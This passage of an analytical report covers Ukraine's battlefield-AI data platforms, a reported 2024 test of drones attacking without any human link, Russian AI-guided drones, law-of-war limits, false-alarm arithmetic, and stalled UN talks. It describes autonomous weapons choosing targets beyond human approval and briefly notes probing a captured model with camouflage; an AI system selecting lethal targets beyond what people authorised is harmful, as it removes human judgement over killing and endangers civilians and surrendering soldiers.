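Collecting and labelling battlefield footage is expensive for a small company. In January 2026, Brave1 opened the Dataroom, a secure online environment where Ukrainian developers can train and test models on data from the war. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*, it runs on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose customers include the Pentagon and the CIA. Developers must pass a security clearance to use it. Ukraine's defence ministry, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute helped set it up.

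The first datasets contained ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, chiefly for software that detects and intercepts Shaheds. This was a sensible place to start because the need was urgent and a picture of a drone against the sky reveals less about Ukrainian positions than a picture of a trench. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from June, says the images show various types of drone in different weather, at different times of day and through different sensors.

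By then more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access. The Insider reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, had said in May that they were training over 80 models. If both figures are about right, some of the companies had yet to train a model of their own. The ministry says the data make recognition significantly more accurate and interceptors quicker to react, but it has not published a comparison of the same interceptor with and without the data.

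### Allies train models without taking the footage

On 12 March 2026 Fedorov announced that allies could train their models on Ukrainian data too. Hunder (2026), in the Reuters report *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, quotes him as saying that the data include millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Allies were to use Avengers Labs, a platform separate from the Dataroom and named after the Avengers team. RBC-Ukraine reports that the platform belongs to the ministry's own technology centre, which develops DELTA.

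The developer submits its training and testing code, and the platform runs that code on the data. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers cannot copy or extract the data. They presumably receive the trained model. This protects the footage but can make the model's mistakes harder to understand. When a model keeps missing a certain vehicle, engineers normally check the images for wrong labels or hidden vehicles, but an outside developer may have to rely on the ministry to do this.

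A cabinet resolution of the same date set the terms. According to the law firm Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), the ministry reviews an application within 30 days and then signs an agreement that covers confidentiality, permitted territory and monitoring. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, while foreign users may have to pay.

The opening took months to put into practice. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*). A month later, the British defence ministry was still inviting proposals from up to a dozen companies (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). In November, Denmark signed a letter of intent that includes access to Avengers Labs (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark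 agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). Ukrainian companies also had to wait until August, although CSIS had described vetted developers training models with Avengers in 2025, so the August opening seems to have widened an existing practice and put it under licence.

### Five million images and two million hours

Published figures for the size of Ukraine's data are hard to compare because they count different things.

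| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 5 million frames (Avengers Labs, August 2026) | Single labelled images |
| 2 million hours (OCHI, December 2024) | Video gathered from drone crews since 2022 |
| Tens of terabytes a day (DELTA, 2025) | Incoming video, photographs, sound and text |
| 100,000 streams a month (DELTA, August 2026) | Drone video that software scans for targets |
| 500,000 hours (Enabled Intelligence, June 2026) | Labelled video that a company offers to customers |

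The Japan Times (2024) reports that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, collects video from over 15,000 drone crews. Its collection is separate from the ministry's, though some footage may be in both. At 30 frames a second, OCHI's two million hours of video contain more than 200 billion frames, while the ministry's 5 million images would make only 46 hours. The ministry's collection may still be more useful for training, because people have chosen and labelled the images. If the images came from tens of thousands of flights, the labellers took at most a few hundred from each on average.

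The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says that software trained on these images detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in the video it scans. The ministry does not explain how it counted the targets. If it counted only those that human analysts had marked, the figure leaves out every target that both the analysts and the software missed, and the true share is lower. The ministry also gives no rate of false alarms, and a program can find more targets by marking more doubtful shapes. An analyst reviewing the video can dismiss false alarms, but no one can do this for a drone that has lost its link to its operator.

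The 500,000 hours belong to Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia that labels data for the American government. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, says in DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) that the footage is labelled and ready for approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, but he did not disclose where it came from. The arrangement looks separate from both Ukrainian platforms, because the company offers the collection through its own library and has said nothing that connects it to Brave1 or the ministry. The two totals can't use the same measure of labelling, since half a million hours contain over 10,000 times as many frames as Avengers Labs has labelled. Enabled Intelligence is probably counting the length of partly labelled videos, or labels that software has carried from frame to frame.

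### Foreign weapons on trial

A foreign company cannot tell from images whether its drone will keep flying near a Russian jammer. In 2025 Brave1 launched "Test in Ukraine", a scheme that lets foreign developers try out drones, robots, AI and electronic warfare equipment in conditions close to combat. CEPA says the developers get feedback directly from frontline users.

CSIS's accounts of trials before the scheme show how useful that feedback can be. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, written with wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its links, which hurt Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian soldiers. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate by camera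 up to 300 metres above the ground instead of 30. By early 2025 the company had shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

Another American company, Shield AI, demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine in 2024. On a test range, the drone kept working while seven powerful jammers ran at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a battery of Buk air-defence missiles and sent back the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The company's engineers were there to help, and one mission is weak evidence of how often the drone would succeed with an ordinary crew. Companies also choose which trials to discuss, and Skydio described the X2's failure once it had a better drone to sell.

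A second resolution, from April 2026, may produce more useful evidence. Asters explains that the ministry previously had no separate procedure for buying new products to test in combat. It can now buy a limited number, including from foreign makers, and give them to selected units. A report then compares the results with the maker's claims, and units can support it with flight logs, video and intercepted Russian radio traffic. If the ministry published these reports, they could settle some of the arguments about hit rates.

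### Who controls what the data produce

Ukraine offers its footage in exchange for better software, an arrangement Fedorov called "win-win". A small company clearly gains, because it could never have filmed thousands of Shaheds itself. Ukraine also gains if the company's model ends up in Ukrainian interceptors. The ministry keeps the images, and it can refuse an applicant or limit where a company may use what it gets.

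Ukraine has less control over what people do with a trained model. The first British project to near deployment is a security system for a military base in the UK. It combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect protesters and hostile intruders. The British government suggests airports and prisons as later sites. Guarding prisons is far removed from helping Ukraine find tanks, and what Ukraine can do about such uses depends on the individual agreements.

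Myronenko says that the software recommends a target and the operator decides. But the ministry says one of the most common uses of models trained on the Avengers data is a machine that enters an area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That wording does not require anyone to approve the target. Britain is looking for technology that works fully when communications fail. Any requirement that an operator approve each strike would have to be in the contract or in the user's own rules, because the training data cannot impose one.

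Unlike an ally, Palantir supplies the software on which the Dataroom runs. Gosselin-Malo's (2026) headline, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, suggests that the company is training its own AI on the data, but the article's summary describes Ukrainian companies training theirs. Whether Palantir may also learn from the data is unclear because, as EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes, public statements do not specify its data rights or the commercial terms.

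If Palantir withdrew, Ukraine would still have the Avengers images and its own platform, so model training could probably recover. Other military work might suffer more. The Insider reports that Ukraine also uses Palantir's systems to combine satellite images and, according to Fedorov, to plan strikes deep inside Russia. Palantir's support for Ukraine is also a political issue. Mukhina (2026) reports in *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash* that Palantir's head for the UK and Europe called backing Ukraine controversial in the United States, while the company's support for Israel draws a backlash in Europe. Fedorov, the partnership's main champion in Kyiv, had resigned as defence minister by August. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, invited him to join a project, but he chose to stay and work in Ukraine.

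In late November, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* ("The Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs platforms will merge to create AI models") reported that the two platforms would merge, particularly to counter Shahed drones. The merger could reduce Ukraine's dependence on Palantir or extend it to the ministry's much broader collection, depending on whose software the combined platform uses.

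### What could leak

Raw footage can reveal where a unit operates, how it attacks and what it is looking for. The ministry therefore removes identifying details and releases images only after a delay, Livingstone reports. State-run UNITED24 Media adds that the platform follows American security guidelines and that outside firms audit it every year.

The delay makes soldiers safer but the images older. A few weeks would hardly matter for images of a Shahed from below, but could matter a good deal for images of a tank with a new kind of cage.

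These precautions protect the images better than the models. A drone carries its model over Russian lines, and some drones fall without exploding. Russian engineers who got past the encryption and ran a model could test camouflage on it until they found a pattern it missed, without needing any of the original footage. Frequent retraining limits the damage, because the next version may not have the same weakness.

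### Whether the lessons travel

The footage from Ukraine does not include jungle or high mountains, and most of the vehicles in it are Russian or Ukrainian, although Kant told DefenseScoop that it includes every weather condition and every type of terrain. Models trained on it may therefore work less well in other wars. Even in Ukraine, the Avengers team's first models lost much of their usefulness within the same year, when the fighting moved away from the roads.

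Some of the data should be much more useful in other wars. A Shahed drone looks much the same over Kuwait as over Kyiv. A model that recognises Russian air-defence launchers would also be useful against any other army that has bought them, at least until its soldiers cover them with something unfamiliar. Infantry are harder to identify, because a model trained to find soldiers among the ruined tree lines of the Donbas has had little training on cities full of civilians.

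Developers disagree about how much the quantity of footage helps. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, credits its results to consistent training on millions of videos. Brian Streem of Vermeer thinks that a team of AI engineers given all of Ukraine's data would not know what to do with it until someone gave them a specific problem. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, says that Ukraine's real advantage is the constant updating. If so, a model that an ally trains only once will soon be out of date. The ally will have to keep getting new images from Ukraine while this war lasts, and film its own if it fights elsewhere.

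## The reported test of drones that chose their own targets

Software trained on battlefield footage can mark soldiers on a pilot's screen, but in most Ukrainian weapons a person decides whether to attack them. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who is building the ALITA interceptor drones, described a test in which nobody made that decision. If his account is right, Ukraine used a fully autonomous weapon against people in 2024.

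### Ten quadcopters with no video link

New Scientist published the account in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Kokhanovskyy said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which onboard software searched a set area and attacked whatever it found. "You cannot see the video, nothing," he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* Some accounts place the test near Bakhmut and others near Chasiv Yar, just to the west, so they may be describing the same stretch of front.

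People chose the area and launched the drones. The software then did everything until the strikes were over, including choosing the targets. Afterwards, people flew piloted drones over the area to check the result and saw a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a truck that had been hit.

The only physical evidence for the story is the bodies and the truck, and it is weak. The front near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 was full of artillery and FPV drones, and either could have killed the two soldiers. Footage of the same ground just before the attack, or fragments of the quadcopters beside the bodies, would better support the claim that the quadcopters killed them. UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that drones choosing their own targets have killed soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones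 Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the claim, because he is chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center and wants Ukraine to permit more autonomy. Craig S. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who moved into drones, and treats the claim as unproven. However, if Kokhanovskyy had invented the result, he would probably have made it more impressive. If one drone hit each of the two soldiers and another hit the truck, three of the ten hit a target, a lower rate than the 43 per cent that Jajcay's team managed by hand. The drones had no video link, so nobody could watch what the other seven did.

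The test is easy to believe. Terminator mode needs simpler software than most of the products Ukrainian units already use, since a drone that attacks everything doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a tractor. The claim that the drones killed the two men is much less certain.

### Earlier and later claims

Small Wars Journal says that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat. But earlier cases may qualify. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces of the Tripoli government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that these drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had chosen a target alone or killed anyone while doing so. The manufacturer said that an operator had to press a button before the drone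 could attack. In October 2023 New Scientist, relying on the maker of Ukraine's Saker Scout drones, reported that the drones were already finding and attacking targets without human help on a small scale.

Kokhanovskyy's story adds a first-hand description of a mission flown with no link to an operator, and of an attempt to check the result. Whether such an attack counts as the first also depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. The broad American definition includes landmines, which have been killing people for well over a century.

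In a more recent case, a small, winged Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian officers and specialists examined the wreckage and concluded that operators had directed the drone towards a particular place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays The New York Times. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of the same report, adds that the investigators had wrecks from several attacks and believed they could prove that the software picked the final target. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia but that buyers can get through resellers. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions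 the difficulty this poses for export controls.

This is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's because other people can examine a wreck. But it still comes from one side in the war, and the computer alone proves little, since the same hardware can follow a target that an operator has marked. The software on it would be stronger evidence. It is also unclear whether the drone selected these three people as targets. It crashed into a wall short of the petrol station and the debris killed them, which could also have happened with a pilot at the controls.

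### A rule without a published text

Ukraine officially doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but what it forbids is unclear. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. In the same article, it says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rule is an internal instruction, which would fit CSIS's 2025 finding that neither Ukrainian law nor policy defined an autonomous weapon.

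Small Wars Journal describes a stricter ban, under which Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that can't be quite right, because it would outlaw target lock, which the government pays for and lists on Brave1 Market. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban that covers only fully autonomous attacks on people. This fits best with the use of interceptors that patrol for Shaheds without waiting for permission.

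Even the narrow version of the rule is unclear about targets with people inside. If it covers only software that looks for human figures, a drone could attack trucks, tanks and occupied command posts without breaking it. If it covers every attack likely to kill someone, it rules out nearly every target at the front except uncrewed machines. Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly hit both soldiers and a truck, so the difference would matter to any judgement of the test, as would the date the rule came into force.

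The legal form matters because a ministry can usually rewrite its own instructions without asking parliament. Kokhanovskyy wants the rule changed, and there are reports of talks about loosening it. A change might permit autonomous attacks on vehicles, or on anything inside an area that a commander has closed off, while keeping the ban on such attacks against soldiers on foot.

### Drones that await only permission

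Several makers say they have the technology ready. The founder of X-Drone, whose software steers long-range drones into fuel tanks, told Chivers that some of the company's quadcopters could attack soldiers without an operator. The founder also said that "any tactical equation that has a person in it could have A.I." The claim about the quadcopters comes from a seller and concerns only what they can do. Around the same time, Chivers wrote in The New York Times that no publicly known drone automated every step of a combat mission.

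Such software has much more difficulty with people than with fuel tanks, because people move and, at the front, mostly wear the same muddy clothing. As Bondar warned, software can't yet reliably identify whose soldiers they are, or whether they are soldiers at all. Before an X-Drone quadcopter flew without an operator, people would have to make sure that only Russian soldiers were in its path.

Odd Systems, the camera maker that has since merged with The Fourth Law, was testing something similar in spring 2026. People planned the mission, but the drones flew the whole route alone and attacked targets that matched a stored database, according to DroneXL (2026). A geofence, or software boundary, was meant to stop them from attacking outside the strike zone or hitting the soldiers who had launched them. This protects civilians outside the zone only if the drone calculates its position correctly.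 Where Russia jams satellite signals, a drone whose calculated position is off by 500 metres will also misplace the geofence by 500 metres.

In such drones the limit on autonomy may be little more than a setting. Just Security notes that in American practice, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A ban on full autonomy would then be easy to adopt or abandon, because neither would require redesigning the drone.

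### What the law of war asks of an attacker

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary law of war applies to them. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia.

An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must assume they are. Software usually produces a score for how closely an image resembles a soldier, so somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the drone may attack. Whoever sets that number decides how much doubt is acceptable, probably weeks before the flight and far from where the drone will use it.

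Attackers must also spare enemy soldiers who clearly show an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported on a Russian soldier near Bakhmut who pleaded with gestures to the camera of a Ukrainian drone. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did so and was taken prisoner. A drone in Terminator mode would presumably have killed him, because it had no instruction to look for a surrender and no link through which anyone could have noticed one.

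Recognising surrender is harder than recognising a person. A soldier lying still may be dead, wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle. Raised arms are a useful sign, but a man aiming a shotgun at the drone has his arms raised too. Developers could train software on examples, and a cautious design would break off the attack whenever the classification was uncertain. Human pilots also misread surrenders and sometimes ignore them deliberately. The points awarded for killing soldiers add an incentive to do so, although prisoners earn more.

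The law accepts that an attack may kill civilians, but forbids it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must judge this for each situation. Destroying an air-defence radar might justify a risk to a nearby house that destroying one motorcycle would not. If it becomes clear during an attack that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, the attacker must call it off.

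None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve each target. They apply to the people who plan and order attacks, who can sometimes meet their obligations in advance. A commander who knows that a small patch of field will contain only Russian soldiers for the next ten minutes has dealt with most of the risk to civilians before launch. Kokhanovskyy's drones relied entirely on that kind of knowledge. "Everything it sees will be killed" describes a weapon that makes no distinctions, so whether it was lawful depended on what the people who drew the boundary knew about who was inside. Even a boundary that enclosed only Russian soldiers would not have protected any who were wounded.

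Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law governs human decisions and so doesn't cover this kind of killing. That seems too pessimistic about the test, since launching ten drones set to attack everything is a human decision. The argument is stronger for software that adapts to its surroundings in ways its users can't predict. If a drone running such software attacks a bus, the commander may truthfully say that nothing in training or tests suggested it would. Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as those who might be blamed, and notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to show what happened.

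### Why a 2 per cent error rate can mean half the targets are wrong

Software that seems accurate can still perform badly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose drones searching an area see 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. The other 980 might be civilians, farm vehicles, wrecks, wounded soldiers or friendly forces. If the software finds 90 per cent of the lawful targets and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of everything else, it will flag 18 lawful targets and about 20 other objects.

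It will then select 18 lawful targets (90 per cent of 20) and about 20 wrong ones (2 per cent of 980), so more than half of its selections will be mistakes. If ten drones each attacked one of the selected objects at random, they would on average hit about five lawful targets and five others.

The reason is that lawful targets are rare. The table keeps the software the same and changes only how many there are.

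| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 20 | 18 | about 20 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | about 20 | 31% |

A developer could therefore get excellent results testing the software on footage full of Russian vehicles, then see it fail on a road where most of the traffic is civilian. Finding all 20 targets instead of 18 would help very little, because the software would still make about 20 wrong selections. For nine in ten of its selections to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

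The type of mistake also matters. Most civilians had fled the area near Chasiv Yar by 2024, so many false alarms there would have been wrecks and tree stumps, and attacking those mainly wastes drones. In an inhabited town, they would be people and cars. A check by an operator helps a great deal in either place. If the operator rejected three-quarters of the wrong selections and kept all the right ones, only five mistakes would remain alongside the 18 lawful targets.

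Nobody outside the defence ministry can do this calculation for the models trained on its images, because the ministry has not published their false alarm rate.

### The argument over the last decision

Some opponents would object even if the error rate were zero. The philosopher Peter Asaro, a long-standing campaigner against such weapons, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force, and that a person must judge in each case whether killing is legitimate. On this view, even a drone that hits the right man has killed him without anyone considering whether he should die.

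But soldiers firing artillery rarely consider individual men either. They fire at a trench or a set of coordinates, and the shell kills whoever is there. Asaro's argument works better if "each case" means each attack on a place that someone has assessed, but then a commander who approves a small area for ten minutes might meet that requirement too. The main question is then how large the area can be, and how long the approval can last, before it becomes meaningless.

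Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, who commented on Kokhanovskyy's claim for New Scientist, has also argued, in a 2022 paper with Alexander Blanchard, that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for anyone to foresee everything they may do. People who use them can therefore take responsibility only by gambling that nothing will go wrong and accepting the blame if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard consider this gamble permissible only with weapons that don't kill. Their argument gives less reason to worry about an interceptor that rams uncrewed Shaheds than about a quadcopter that hunts infantry. The argument would be weaker if developers could show how often a weapon errs in a given setting, as armies can for the spread of artillery shells.

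The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts think they would be safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish version of the Times report on Zaporizhzhia. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could be safer because they feel no fear or desire for revenge, and can hold their fire because losing one is only a financial loss. A drone built on that principle would refuse doubtful targets, whereas drones in Terminator mode, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, accepted them.

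Ukrainians who argue for more autonomy in weapons tend to base their case on national survival. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law said that Russia and China work without comparable restraints and warned, "We could literally regulate ourselves to death." Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can.

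This is a strong argument for arming Ukraine with drones that survive jamming, but a less clear one for letting them choose whom to kill. With target lock, a person still chooses the target, and the drone can get through jamming near it. Full autonomy helps when the link fails before the pilot has found a target. Jajcay's team lost some sorties that way, but his figures don't show how many. If the number is small, Ukraine gives up little by keeping a person in charge of the decision, though the number could become large if Russia moves its jammers far enough forward.

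Hoskins also thinks that a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a faster and more authoritative machine. He argues that operators gain nothing by disagreeing with it, even when they are right. He is probably right about crews who approve dozens of targets an hour. But in the example above, an operator who caught even half of the wrong selections would prevent ten mistaken attacks, so even a tired operator's check can be worth having. His criticism is a good reason to slow the work down and show operators a clear picture, but not to remove them.

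Soldiers quoted on the subject mostly want people to keep deciding whether to attack. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones and take great care to avoid civilian deaths, according to InternetUA, which relays Ars Technica's doubts about the test. Soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) also said that the decision to attack stays with people. They would be unlikely to tell a journalist otherwise, but they have a selfish reason to mean it, since an unsupervised drone that can't tell uniforms apart may attack them. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting, whatever today's soldiers prefer.

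### What an approval covers when the link is gone

Most attacks fall between Terminator mode and a fully piloted flight. A pilot who has locked on to a truck may lose the link up to a minute before impact. The attack is not fully autonomous, because a human chose the target, but nobody can call off the drone if the driver gets out with raised hands.

Armies have long used weapons they can't recall after firing. A long-range shell, for example, may be in the air for about a minute. But a shell lands where the gunner aimed even if the target has left, while a drone can follow its target and may chase a truck from an empty road into a crowded market. The strike was approved for the truck in one place, and the expected civilian harm depends on where the truck is hit.

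The software may also lose the truck behind some trees and pick up a different one that the pilot never approved. Legally and morally, this comes close to a machine choosing its own target, although the maker would describe the drone as having a human in the loop. A drone that looks for the nearest similar object goes beyond the pilot's approval, while one that breaks off when it loses its target, or searches only the spot where the target disappeared and requires a close match, stays within it.

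The original American directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The Insider described the Hornet drone as choosing a target itself after losing contact, which would break that rule if the description is accurate. The rule would allow an Underdog module to keep following the marked object.

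### The American directive

The Pentagon replaced that version with the current one, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when soldiers use a weapon, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them. Although many people think otherwise, the directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, so in principle the Pentagon could approve a drone that chooses its own targets.

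Terminator mode would probably struggle to pass such a review. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) summarised the directive as requiring weapons to work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow someone to end their use. Kokhanovskyy's drones had a set area, but nobody could stop them after they switched modes, though an onboard timer could have partly replaced that control.

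CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026, five days before the New Scientist article, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Gallego feared that a hurried revision would cut testing or weaken human judgement to field weapons faster. A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but commanders who lose targets while asking permission may use each review to push for a looser reading of "appropriate", a word the directive does not precisely define.

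### From "negotiate" to "elaborate" in Geneva

International talks have been slower. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026, UNN reported that a requirement for a person to check the target before a strike had been dropped from the draft rules under pressure from the United States and Russia. On 29 October, 163 countries nevertheless voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

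The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states were pushing for new law of some kind. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty, describes how the wording changed through the last night. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were no longer in the text.

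On 21 November, governments decided to begin drafting rules and to finish by 2028. The Science Diplomat noted that month that they had not settled whether the rules will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners thought it achieved little. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises The Guardian, blames Russia for stalling from the opening day. It is less critical of the American delegates, who it says sought a consensus while resisting a binding treaty. The United States had suggested taking five years, although Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that governments can negotiate a treaty in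 15 months.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. This is compatible with Ukrainian manufacturers' complaints about restraint, because a rule that also bound Russia would remove their main objection. But it would be very difficult to check whether Russia obeyed. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change could let a quadcopter that previously waited for approval attack on its own.

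Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia has no veto. Campaigners did that with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting ban, though Russia and the United States did not. Ukraine joined, but in June 2025 President Zelenskyy signed a decree to leave, on the grounds that Russia was using mines without those limits.

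## How fast the weapons have changed, and what sets the pace

The governments that met in Geneva have until 2028 to draft rules on autonomous weapons, and the weapons will probably be quite different by then. NORDA Dynamics increased Underdog's lock range fivefold in at most 18 months. The Bumblebee went from hitting a cellar entrance to hitting a moving armoured vehicle in four months. But the software has spread much more slowly than it has improved, and most Ukrainian FPV drones still need a pilot all the way to the target.

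### Eight cases side by side

In the table, Swarmer stands for the systems that let one crew control several drones, because its dates are better documented than Pasika's.

| Case | First used | Main improvement | Time taken | Source of feedback | Decision left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog | Probably 2024 | Lock range from 400 to 2,000 metres | At most 18 months | Frontline pilots, company tests | Choosing and approving the target |
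| Bumblebee | December 2024 | From a cellar entrance to a moving armoured vehicle | 4 months | Flight logs, messages from pilots | Choosing and approving the target |
| Vermeer's navigation module | By May 2024 | From prototypes to a standard box | About a year | Deep-strike units | Choosing the target before launch |
| Swarmer | April 2024 | From three drones to more than ten | About 2 years | Combat missions | Marking targets, ordering strikes |
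| Merops | May 2025 | An answer to Shaheds that dodge | 2 weeks | Combat against Shaheds | Whether to attack |
| ePoints | 2024 | Reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 12 | About 11 months | Videos of hits | What to reward, what to buy |
| Training data | 2022 | Dataroom access for over 100 companies | 5 months | Drone footage | What to label, which model to use |
| Kokhanovskyy's test | 2024, by his account | None reported | – | A flight over the area afterwards | The area and the launch |

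These times cannot be used to rank the developers, because they cover very different amounts of work. Merops's engineers solved one problem in two weeks, while Swarmer spent two years making its software handle larger groups.

Only two weapons have dates from which to estimate the average time between versions. NORDA reached the fifth version of Underdog's software in the summer of 2025. New versions came about every four and a half months if the first dates from the start of serial production in early 2024, or about every two months if it dates from the universal box that NORDA presented late that year. The Bumblebee's second version, which has new hardware, was ready for the Pentagon to evaluate about 14 months after the first began combat trials, though pilots had downloaded many software updates in between.

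### Updates, mass supply and share in use

People who say that these weapons are changing fast may be talking about any of three things.

- **Update speed** is the time between a problem at the front and new software that deals with it. For the best-run projects it is a matter of weeks.
- **Time to mass supply** runs from the first working prototype, or the first combat use, to the point where ordinary units receive the weapon in quantity.
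- **Share in use** is the proportion of all drones that have the new software.

Quick technical fixes don't always lead to quick adoption. Merops's engineers responded to the Shaheds' dodging in two weeks, but a year later piloted interceptors without its software still made most of the interceptions.

Time to mass supply is easiest to compare for four weapons, two of them Russian. The Institute for the Study of War measures the time between the first showing of the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone, and the start of its serial production. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* gives figures for the Molniya, the cheap winged drone that Russia uses in large numbers.

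| Weapon | Starting point | Sign of mass supply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | In use by March 2025 | Tens of thousands a month, July 2026 | 16 |
| Bumblebee | First combat, December 2024 | Tens of thousands delivered, April 2026 | 16 |
| Molniya | First combat reports, May 2024 | About 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025 | 16 |
| Tyuvik | First shown, June 2024 | Start of serial production, May 2025 | 11 |

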